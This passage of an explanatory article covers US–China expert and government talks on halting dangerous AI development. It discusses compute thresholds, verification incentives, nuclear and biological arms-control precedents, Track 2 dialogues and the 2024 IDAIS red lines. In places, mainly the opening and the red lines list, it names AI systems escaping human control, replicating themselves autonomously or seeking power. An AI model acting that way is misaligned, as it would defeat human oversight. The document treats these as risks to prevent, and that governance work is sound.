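# Talks between AI researchers and governments on halting dangerous AI development

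## What halting dangerous AI means, and who talks to whom

Since 2019, scientists, research institutes and AI companies have tried to persuade governments, especially those of the United States and China, to restrict or stop the development of AI that could cause a catastrophe. The harms they fear range from terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon to AI systems permanently escaping human control. Some want little more than a promise that governments will warn each other of accidents, while others want a treaty that bans anyone from building the most powerful systems. In either case, the talks are mainly about who would have to stop doing what, and how the others would know that they had stopped.

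### What there is to stop

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers train the model by processing enormous quantities of data on specialised chips and gradually adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. They don't write its behaviour by hand, so no one can work out that behaviour by reading the weights. After training, anyone who has the weights can run the model, which is called inference. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training.

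Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, takes thousands of chips. The usual measure of this effort is training compute, the total arithmetic used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how to build a "pause button" for AI, calls training compute a key factor in what a model can do. This makes it appealing to set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Officials can also estimate the size of a training run before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

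*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out in full who would have to stop what. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, in which nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it at a monitored site. The draft also restricts research towards more capable general models, so some people would have to stop their work. Perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to that research.

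The rule is strict enough to forbid anyone to train an equivalent of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 from scratch, since that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although existing models could keep running. The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an independent American organisation that favours a halt lasting decades if necessary. Its staff concede that the political will for the proposal does not exist.

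### What spreads, and how fast

A halt fails if the means of building dangerous AI reach someone it doesn't cover. Such spread, called proliferation, is also a concern with nuclear weapons, but nuclear negotiators had the advantage that a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Few plants can make either material, inspectors can weigh it, and any theft reduces the owner's stock.

Chips come closest to that. They are physical, expensive and specialised, and nearly all of them depend on a handful of suppliers. For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. But companies have already bought huge numbers of chips for ordinary business, and the same chip can serve customers one day and train a model the next, so monitoring only new chips would not be enough.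 Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on how many chips go unmonitored, even if they are a small share of the world's stock.

A model's weights are a file, so a thief can copy them without anything going missing, and no one can recall a copy once it is out. Containing them therefore means guarding the data centre that holds them for as long as the model remains dangerous.

Research methods are even harder to control. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) describes how employees move between laboratories, publish their research and post breakthroughs on the company's internal chat. Better methods also weaken any limit on chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP, the bottom of their monitored range, would match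 today's run of 10²⁴ after a little more than four years. The compute needed can also fall suddenly. According to the same line of research, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut it about sevenfold on its own. Scher and colleagues therefore argue for restricting research as well as hardware, though they call restricting research "normally a bad idea".

### From incident notice to full halt

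The restrictions under discussion vary considerably in what a government would have to do, and even more in what it would have to let others see.

| Restriction | What a party undertakes | What the others need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | To warn the other side quickly of a serious AI accident or attack | Very little; the duty begins once something has gone wrong |
| Reporting duty | To make developers tell the state about incidents, large training runs or test results | Whether the reports are complete |
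| Red line | Never to develop or allow a named capability or use of AI | What a model can do, and how its owner uses it |
| Pacing | To delay the date at which developers reach a given capability, without necessarily stopping work | The speed of progress inside laboratories |
| Capped training | Not to train above a compute threshold | How many chips exist and what they have computed |
| Full halt | To stop training or deploying a stated class of systems | All of that, plus hidden sites and research |

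The order is rough, because a red line against letting AI launch nuclear weapons would hardly affect a developer, whereas one against superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at every mental task) would amount to a halt. A government also can't always take the weakest measure, incident notice, by itself. Washington and Beijing chose this measure in September 2026, when they agreed to what *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence" (SI) is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. But Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, observed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must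 be to qualify.

Arms control has usually begun with modest measures and added stronger ones over time. Scher and colleagues lay out similar stages, from confidence-building up to their full agreement, but they also give a reason not to move through them slowly. Monitoring training is enough only until somebody trains a model that can do catastrophic harm merely by running. After that, the rules have to cover every machine that could run it.

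A country that halts alone gains little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up with a paused United States in around six months. If the United States and China both paused, they estimate that a third country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) also starts from a six-month lead but estimates that closing it would take twelve months. In that model, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge that leaks from the leader, so the follower slows down as it runs out of things to copy. Gan's figures are inputs to a scenario, not measurements.

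### The parties

Of the participants in these talks, only ministries can bind a country, but they lack time and technical depth. They also come with different purposes. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in earlier official talks and treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing seemed to value them more as support for the overall relationship. Their clearest shared interest is keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in AI Safety in China, described halting such proliferation as the aim of renewed talks.

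Research bodies, the organisations whose staff study AI, bring the knowledge. Company laboratories have the most of it, along with the chips, model weights and experiment logs. A laboratory that slows down alone loses ground to competitors, so it has reason to welcome a rule that binds them all, but it has an equally good reason to fear inspectors who would see its trade secrets. The AI Frontiers article counters that states can steal those secrets anyway. That may be true, but a government may still be reluctant to sign a treaty that gives its rival access to them.

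Government testing institutes, the state bodies that examine models for dangerous abilities, can give officials a judgement that does not come from the company selling the model. Triolo thinks these institutes could also staff an incident channel. They need access to models, which companies or legislators control. Academic scientists have colleagues in the other country and usually have no product to protect, though limits on research would affect them too. Independent institutes have time to draft treaties and study old ones, and they want influence. Many, like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, arrive with a firm view of the right outcome, and officials discount their advice for that reason, or should.

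The United States and China could learn from each other. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysis, the United States may lead in tests and safeguards, while China has four years' experience registering and testing models under detailed regulation. On this account, exchanging knowledge need not be a concession, though American officials tend to present it as one.

### Three tracks

Diplomats classify such meetings by who takes part. In Track 1, officials speak for their governments. The Center for Data Innovation defines Track 1.5 as a mix of officials and outside experts, and Track 2 as unofficial participants only. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports on a meeting in Beijing on 25 August 2026, where Chinese government agencies and think tanks discussed AI and trade with American participants, including the Asia Society.

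The longest-running Track 2 talks on AI and national security link the Brookings Institution in Washington with Tsinghua University in Beijing. R. David Edelman, a former US official who has taken part for seven years, explains in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that private experts have time for hundred-hour conversations and fifty-page studies of each issue, which officials don't, and that governments can disown whatever the experts come up with. He says interest keeps the talks going and trust has little to do with it. The talks are unofficial, but the two think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to their governments, according to Xiao and Zhu in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*.

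Edelman notes that "intergovernmental" talks generally exclude companies, which invented most of this technology. That gap in Track 1 matters more for AI than it did for warheads. No state has a monopoly on AI, and partly for that reason, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* assigns dangerous capabilities and proliferation to governments, technical standards to governments and companies together, and new or unsettled ideas to Track 2.

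Guest and Williams (2024) warn in *Topics for track IIs* that participants in talks may reveal how to build stronger systems, or how strong their country's systems already are. Some safety techniques also make a model more obedient and therefore more useful, including to a military. Guest and Williams list safer subjects, including testing practices, lessons from regulation and setting red lines.

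### When cheating pays

Whoever negotiates it, a halt needs verification, which is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping the agreement. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips in declared data centres have been computing (workload verification) and whether there are undeclared data centres. A simple calculation gives a first estimate of how good the inspectors must be.

Suppose two countries have agreed to halt and one considers training in secret. Let G be what it gains, compared with keeping its word, if it gets away with it. Let L be what it loses if the others catch it, and p the chance that they do. Cheating pays when

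(1 − p)G > pL, which is the same as p < G / (G + L).

If a government gains 10 from undetected cheating (G) and loses 5 if caught (L), it expects to benefit from cheating until the chance of detection (p) reaches two thirds. At an even chance of detection, the expected gain is 5 and the expected loss 2.5, so a calculating government cheats. Inspectors could raise p, but a harsher response would also deter cheating. If L were 20, a one-in-three chance of detection would be enough.

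Gan builds a fuller version with four outcomes. A country gets 3.2 if it breaks out secretly and wins, 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If a country cheats and the other side catches it in time, they end up in the open race. So G is 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7, L is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, and cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection reaches about 32%. The payoffs are illustrative, and the threshold only marks where cheating becomes a bad bet. At that threshold, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so the threshold offers little protection if successful cheating leads to catastrophe.

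The harder condition is detecting cheating "in time", which means before the cheat has secured the gain and with enough time left to respond. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats on the first day needs twelve months to overtake the paused leader. Because computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, a follower that cheats after two years needs only 5.74 months. Inspections with a 32% chance of exposing the cheating within the longer period have about a 17% chance within the shorter one. More intensive monitoring could make up the difference, but in this example, after 18.9 months, it costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties.

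All of this assumes a government that would rather win than see both sides stop. Some people in the race clearly think that way; an essay in Lawfare describes participants who believe that the winner will "rule the world". For a government that prefers a mutual halt to winning, G is negative, so cheating would leave it worse off even if nobody is watching. The two kinds of government may differ only in their estimate of the danger. Gan sets the risk of catastrophe at 20% when one country advances alone. If that risk were above 34% and the other numbers stayed the same, winning would be worth less than a mutual pause. Evidence about risk, which is what scientists are best placed to supply, can therefore change what a government wants from the talks.

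A government that would prefer to stop would still ask for verification, because its worst outcome is waiting while the other side advances. It needs assurance that its rival has stopped, but doesn't need to be deterred itself. In a model of competing firms described in the newsletter Import AI (2026), low trust always leads to a ruinous race, moderate trust can lead to either an immediate stop or a ruinous race, and sufficiently fast detection makes stopping self-sustaining. A government that intends to win also has every reason to tell negotiators that it would prefer to stop, so inspectors have to plan for governments that lie.

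## What scientists achieved in nuclear and biological arms control, 1945–1992

The physicists who built the atomic bomb were soon advising governments on how to verify an agreement with a rival that might lie. People who want an agreement on AI often draw on what happened to that advice, and on later cases in which scientists helped to limit weapons or failed to.

### The plan to own the mines

In 1944, before the atomic bomb had been built, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin negotiating joint control. Churchill thought this was close to a crime, as Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a history written with AI in mind.

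After Hiroshima, officials listened more to the scientists. In early 1946, a small board advising the US State Department worked out a system for international control of atomic energy. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, taught the other members the physics and drafted most of what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

The board first considered banning the bomb and sending inspectors, but soon gave up the idea. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. Few good scientists would want that job. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind, and they could not search for kinds of factory they had never heard of. Worse, much of the work was nearly identical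 for peaceful and military purposes, so countries would suspect each other, and that suspicion would give them a reason to start secret programmes.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments and giving it to a United Nations authority, which would own the uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material. Inspectors would not have to judge what a national enrichment plant was for, because having one would be a breach. The authority would spread its own plants among several countries, so that none would be far ahead if the plan collapsed. The plan was conceivable only because nobody could make a bomb without uranium.

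The plan also relied on Oppenheimer's mistaken hope that reactor fuel could be "denatured," or made useless for bombs by mixing in another isotope, so that countries could safely run their own power stations. Other scientists criticized the idea as soon as the report came out.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan at the UN. Baruch changed the plan to leave most mining to private industry and to add swift punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. He also made a survey of Soviet resources the first step, while the United States would give up little until later. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, information about their uranium deposits and about the state of their research, and that the United States wanted both before deciding whether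 to make a deal. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries destroy all atomic bombs within three months and that each punish its own violators. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would probably have failed even with better diplomacy, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet government like a threat to its survival. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. *Cold War to Code War*, an account of the lessons for AI by the campaign group ControlAI, is too general in attributing the failure to countries' refusal to give up sovereignty even for their own good.

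The scientists had warned that there was no atomic secret to keep and that the Soviet Union would have a bomb within a few years, and it tested one in August 1949. But being right gave them little influence. Many had spent 1946 lobbying over who should run the American atomic programme, and Baruch's appointment caught them unprepared. Truman, who had met Oppenheimer once in private, called him a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him at a distance.

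### Three inspections or seven

For the next decade the United States wanted controls in place before any ban on nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. By 1957 public alarm about radioactive fallout had pushed both governments towards the more limited goal of ending nuclear tests.

That July, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, in response to a manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein. The Pugwash conferences became the model for what diplomats now call Track 2. Many participants advised ministers at home, so ideas that no official could safely propose might still reach governments. It is hard to prove that Pugwash led to any treaty. Its most concrete contribution to the test ban came in 1962, when American and Soviet participants jointly proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations on each other's territory.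 Khrushchev took up the idea within months.

Official talks on a nuclear test ban also began with scientists. President Eisenhower wanted experts to settle how to detect tests before diplomats discussed a ban. Khrushchev objected that a ban was a political matter, then agreed, and the Conference of Experts met in Geneva in July and August 1958. The experts had little trouble working out how to detect tests in the air or the sea. Underground tests were harder because they send out seismic waves much like those of a small earthquake, and the experts had data from only one fully contained underground test, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion called Rainier.

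*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how the experts then designed a monitoring network. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts, which he thought would identify 90% of events at five kilotons and above. Both sides accepted his design. The remaining 10% would still require on-site inspection, and the Soviets estimated there would be 20 such events a year, while the Americans estimated 100. The experts did not settle whether Moscow could veto an inspection.

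The agreement soon came apart. New American tests that October gave seismologists more data, and the Americans concluded that small explosions were harder to identify than the experts had thought. When the two sides met again in late 1959, they split along national lines over the same records, as Barth describes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. The Americans fitted the formula

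M = 3.65 + log Y,

where M is the seismic magnitude and Y the explosive yield in kilotons. The Soviet scientists excluded some of the data, recalculated other values and preferred

M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y.

For a one-kiloton test, log Y is zero, so the formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-point drop in magnitude, so the lower figure implies about three and a half times as many earthquakes that inspectors might mistake for a bomb. The Americans put the number at 25,000 a year. The Soviet delegation first said 7,400, then 3,000 in its final report.

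Both delegations may have been honest, since the data were thin enough for each to interpret them in its government's favor. Nationality seems to have influenced the scientists' positions more than personal politics did. Hans Bethe, an American physicist who strongly supported arms control, defended a theory that a country could cheat by muffling large underground tests, although the theory threatened the treaty he wanted. The Soviet scientists dismissed it as speculation.

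The diplomats still had to agree on the number of on-site inspections. In 1960, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the United States suggested 20 a year and the Soviet Union three. The Soviet Union later withdrew its offer, saying the West only wanted to send spies. Khrushchev revived the idea in a letter to Kennedy on 19 December 1962. He believed an American negotiator had told a Soviet colleague that two to four inspections would be enough, but the American denied saying this. By February 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

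Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could tolerate, as an essay in War on the Rocks puts it. No seismologist had calculated either one. Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. That summer the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty, so it required no inspections, and they finished in 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

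The Limited Test Ban Treaty dealt with radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Over the next three decades governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Those tests gave seismologists the data they had lacked in Geneva. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard Washington wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the 1958 network, and that with the network monitoring would have been about ten times better than that standard. The difficulty of verification therefore helps explain why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests, but it does not explain well why governments took until 1996 to agree on the text of a full ban.

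### Instruments on the other side's soil

In 1986, American officials were still citing verification as an obstacle. That year the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to try verification by setting up seismic stations near both countries' main nuclear test sites. By July, American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan.

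The Soviet Union had suspended testing the year before, so the scientists had no explosions to record. Instead, they measured background noise and how well the local rock carried seismic waves, information any monitoring network would need. When Soviet testing resumed in 1987, they had to switch their instruments off during the tests. The stations therefore never verified a ban, but they showed that the Soviet government would let Americans run instruments deep inside its territory, which sceptics had long said it would never do. The project would not have happened without Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted publicity for his testing moratorium.

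Governments went further in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the two missiles as externally identical, while Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* mentions only an identical first stage. Either way, inspectors could not rely on sight to tell them apart. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons, which inspectors could measure with a detector outside the missile's canister. The measurement showed whether a missile was a banned SS-20 and revealed little else about its warheads.

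In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds no known major failure in the INF verification system or in the strongest systems for other kinds of nuclear treaty. However, there were few known attempts to cheat, and the record excludes any violations that went undetected. Weaker systems clearly failed. For years, inspectors checking that countries were not acquiring nuclear weapons concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, governments gave inspectors much stronger powers.

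### What biologists stopped, and what they missed

Biologists halted some of their own research, which the physicists never managed to do. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results might cause disease. The moratorium was voluntary and nobody monitored it, but researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research it funded.

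The moratorium is an encouraging precedent for a short halt among scientists. It is a weak precedent for a halt among AI companies because it lasted about seven months and affected a small field in which people knew one another's work, most depended on public grants, and hardly anyone had a product to sell.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation.

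In 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to renounce biological weapons, heard Soviet doctors present that explanation in 1988 and thought it plausible. The next year Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Meselson's team began investigating in Sverdlovsk that year and eventually traced the deaths to anthrax carried downwind from the plant. Contacts between scientists had failed to expose the lie and had even lent it some credibility.

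Inspectors might also have struggled, because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, as the War on the Rocks essay points out, and the surrounding plant may contain legitimate commercial secrets. These difficulties help explain why the convention still has no standing verification system, although disputes over export controls and defensive research also contributed.

### How far the nuclear analogy holds

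Outsiders can find and count large AI data centres, as they can missile silos, but a data centre, like a fermenter, can be used for either harmless or dangerous work.

Baker makes the best case for the comparison, partly by limiting it to rules on training with large numbers of specialised chips, checked through mechanisms built into the chips themselves. States have accepted comparable intrusions before. Nearly all disclosed where their nuclear energy plants were, and the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker roughly calculates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections do, or less. But engineers would first have to find ways to check chips without exposing their users' data. Baker also wants governments to start early with a limited system, because the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. The superpowers,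 for instance, let inspectors see intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. He concedes that governments currently care less about AI security and would probably tolerate less inconvenience for it.

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, identify what would be hardest to replace: a physical measurement that both sides accept.

Inspectors could identify an SS-20 missile by the neutrons it emitted, but no one can reliably tell what an AI model will do by observing it from outside or examining its weights. Researchers are trying to interpret the weights, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all other experts would accept. The nuclear precedents therefore support limits on hardware much better than they support a ban on a dangerous capability. But even monitoring hardware may expose secrets unrelated to compliance.

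Another difference is that private companies are building AI and earning money from it, whereas governments built the bomb. In the 1940s nobody knew what nuclear energy was worth commercially, and only a few sites used it. AI also changes faster than negotiators usually work, so a treaty may be out of date by the time anyone signs it. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for arms control proper, and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without setting limits.

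Zaidi and Dafoe also object that nuclear limits were easier to accept because a country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from more warheads. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. Negotiators in 1946 had also seen what the bomb did to two cities, whereas the worst dangers of AI are still partly theoretical. Calls for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency have prompted a debate, and such differences have led several nuclear specialists to advise against copying nuclear governance too closely, according to an essay published by CIRSD.

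The 1946 board's argument against relying on inspection applies well to AI, because permitted and dangerous AI work can look the same for even longer than reactor and bomb work did. Its remedy would be harder to apply to AI, because an international authority would have to take the largest data centres from some of the world's richest companies, whereas in 1946 there was no nuclear power industry to take over.

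## First talks and first promises, 2019–2024

American and Chinese experts were discussing the dangers of AI more than four years before their governments met on the subject. In July 2019, after a session on AI at Tsinghua University's World Peace Forum in Beijing, people from Brookings proposed regular talks to Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The two institutions held their first round that October. Participants described the mostly private meetings in a public discussion, Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

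### Inside the Brookings–Tsinghua talks

The talks dealt with military uses of AI, not with stopping its development. Chris Meserole, who helped start them at Brookings, recalls that people were alarmed by how fast AI was improving after the program AlphaGo beat the best human Go players. Both governments were talking about an arms race but had little dialogue with each other. He hoped the two countries could work out norms that others would later adopt, as he thinks happened with nuclear weapons.

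Some participants had close ties to their governments. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's former head of policy under President Biden, led the American team in the later rounds. According to Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), the Chinese team included two retired senior colonels from the National Defense University, a specialist in military law, an engineer who studies how people work with machines, and "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Two private philanthropies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the meetings. By January 2025 the teams had met eleven times, in third countries or, during the pandemic, online.

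The participants published nothing for the first few years, which eased some of the pressure on them. Before the early rounds, each side sent the other short papers on agreed subjects. Meserole thinks the most useful ones explained how AI systems fail. If one country believes that the other doesn't understand these failures and will rush its systems into service, it has a reason to rush its own. Written evidence that the other side does understand them weakens that reason, although it can't show that the other side's army will listen to its experts.

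The teams also worked through invented crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, began with simple cases, and the first set included AI and nuclear weapons. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. Later, when the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side and tried to stop a conventional war from escalating after an AI error. The teams took turns choosing the scenarios, and Schneider learned from their choices which dangers worried each team most.

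DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes a similar exercise from a series of talks whose organiser it doesn't name. In the scenario, one country's weapon kills another country's pilot, and the weapon's owner blames the algorithm. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe this unless the owner had already done extensive safety testing and been open about it. They then drafted standards for investigating such accidents, because neither country would let the other's investigators in. In one blunt exchange, a Chinese participant suggested a 75% safety level, and the Americans asked whether he would accept a one-in-four chance of an accident. He asked in reply what would be lost: "One dead American?" The American who told the story thought the Chinese participant might have been joking.

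Much of the work was defining terms. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre and took part in the DefenseScoop series, says that the two sides talked past each other about autonomous weapons until both wrote down their definitions. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams compiled a glossary, for which Tsinghua had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42. Tsinghua CISS reported a "joint interpretation" of 25, but that phrase overstates how much they agreed. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, for the first six terms the teams compared the definitions their governments had already published and did not look for a shared one. Dong Ting, who worked on the Chinese side of the glossary, defends this method, saying that comparing what each country means by "meaningful human control" shows where they see different risks.

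Weeks before the first official talks in 2024, Brookings also listed some principles the two teams agreed on. AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight, and humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. These were the views of private citizens, and "appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. Schneider added that the United States had published policies on military AI while the participants were still waiting for China to do so, which made it harder to compare what the two armed forces intended. Members of both delegations also wrote a paper, Brookings' *Steps Toward AI Governance in the Military Domain*.

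The teams were further apart on whether anyone would soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds human thinking in general. This question matters most for a halt, because a government that thinks AGI is far off has little reason to accept a halt meant to prevent it. Ryan Hass, who moderated the discussion, had found his Chinese colleagues more doubtful that AGI would come soon. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar on the Chinese team, said he didn't believe current methods would lead there. Dong attributed the doubt to philosophical traditions and to Chinese investors who want a quick return. Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, said experts in China also disagreed fiercely about AGI.

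Most unofficial talks also leaned towards diplomacy and defence. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, counted eight AI-focused dialogues between China and Western countries since 2022, only two of which dealt mainly with the safety of frontier models. Most participants were foreign policy and military experts, with fewer scientists or people from industry. In April 2024 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, started a forum on AI and biology, one of the gaps Concordia had pointed out. Concordia's count had reached 12 by 2026, according to Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*.

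### The warnings of 2023

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, drew many more people into the argument. On 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Elon Musk.

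No leading laboratory paused and no government imposed a moratorium. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail, though he said OpenAI was not then training GPT-5. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. The letter had called for a public, verifiable pause but didn't say how to verify it, and OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training compute secret, so outsiders couldn't know exactly where the limit lay. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI law cited the letter when they asked President Biden and the head of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, to call a world summit on AI.

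On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, and a few Chinese academics, including Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The statement called for no specific measures, which helps explain why they were willing to sign. IAPS, the American think tank that published Guest and Williams's advice on Track 2, knew of fewer such warnings from the leaders of Chinese AI companies.

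Von der Leyen quoted the sentence in her annual address that September, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in October, shortly before he hosted a summit on AI safety. Sunak had announced the summit in June, within nine days of the statement's release, but he had also met the heads of the same three companies the week before the statement came out. The statement probably helped bring about the summit, but it would be hard to show that it did more than the private meeting.

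OpenAI had published its own proposal on 22 May. Altman and two colleagues wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. An international authority would inspect systems above some threshold of capability or computing power, restrict their use and require audits. They also suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year, an early proposal for what the industry now calls pacing. None of this would have applied to the products OpenAI was selling, whose risks the company compared to those of other internet technologies.

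In June António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said he liked the idea of such an agency but that only member states could create one, which they have not done. In September 2024 the expert body he appointed to study the question recommended a scientific panel and regular policy talks, and left an agency as a later option if the risks grew. At a UN conference in Geneva in 2026, Edelman, the former US official on the Brookings team, still heard people in the hallways ask for an IAEA for AI. He told Brookings he thought a single location for all these concerns was "a tall order", partly because international organisations may be slower than governments, which already can't keep up.

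### Scientists agree on red lines

While these warnings were mostly Western, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) aimed to get Chinese and Western scientists to sign the same text. Four well-known computer scientists convened them: Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Because such prominent people from both China and the West took part, the statements carried more weight than a think tank's paper would, although the scientists spoke only for themselves.

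The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. In a signed statement, about two dozen participants asked governments to register the most capable models and require independent audits. They wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also wanted owners to be required to shut down every copy of an AI system that crossed certain red lines, but they did not yet say what those lines should be.

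In March 2024 a second meeting, in Beijing, did. Hinton signed this time, and so did some Chinese business figures, according to IAPS. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) lists the five red lines by name. In substance, they were:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Building a new system of similar or greater ability also counts.
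- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence "unduly". Unlike the first, this line concerns what a system does, so a tester would have to catch it acting.
- **Assisting weapons development.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or to break the biological or chemical weapons conventions. To apply it, a tester has to estimate how much someone could have done without AI.
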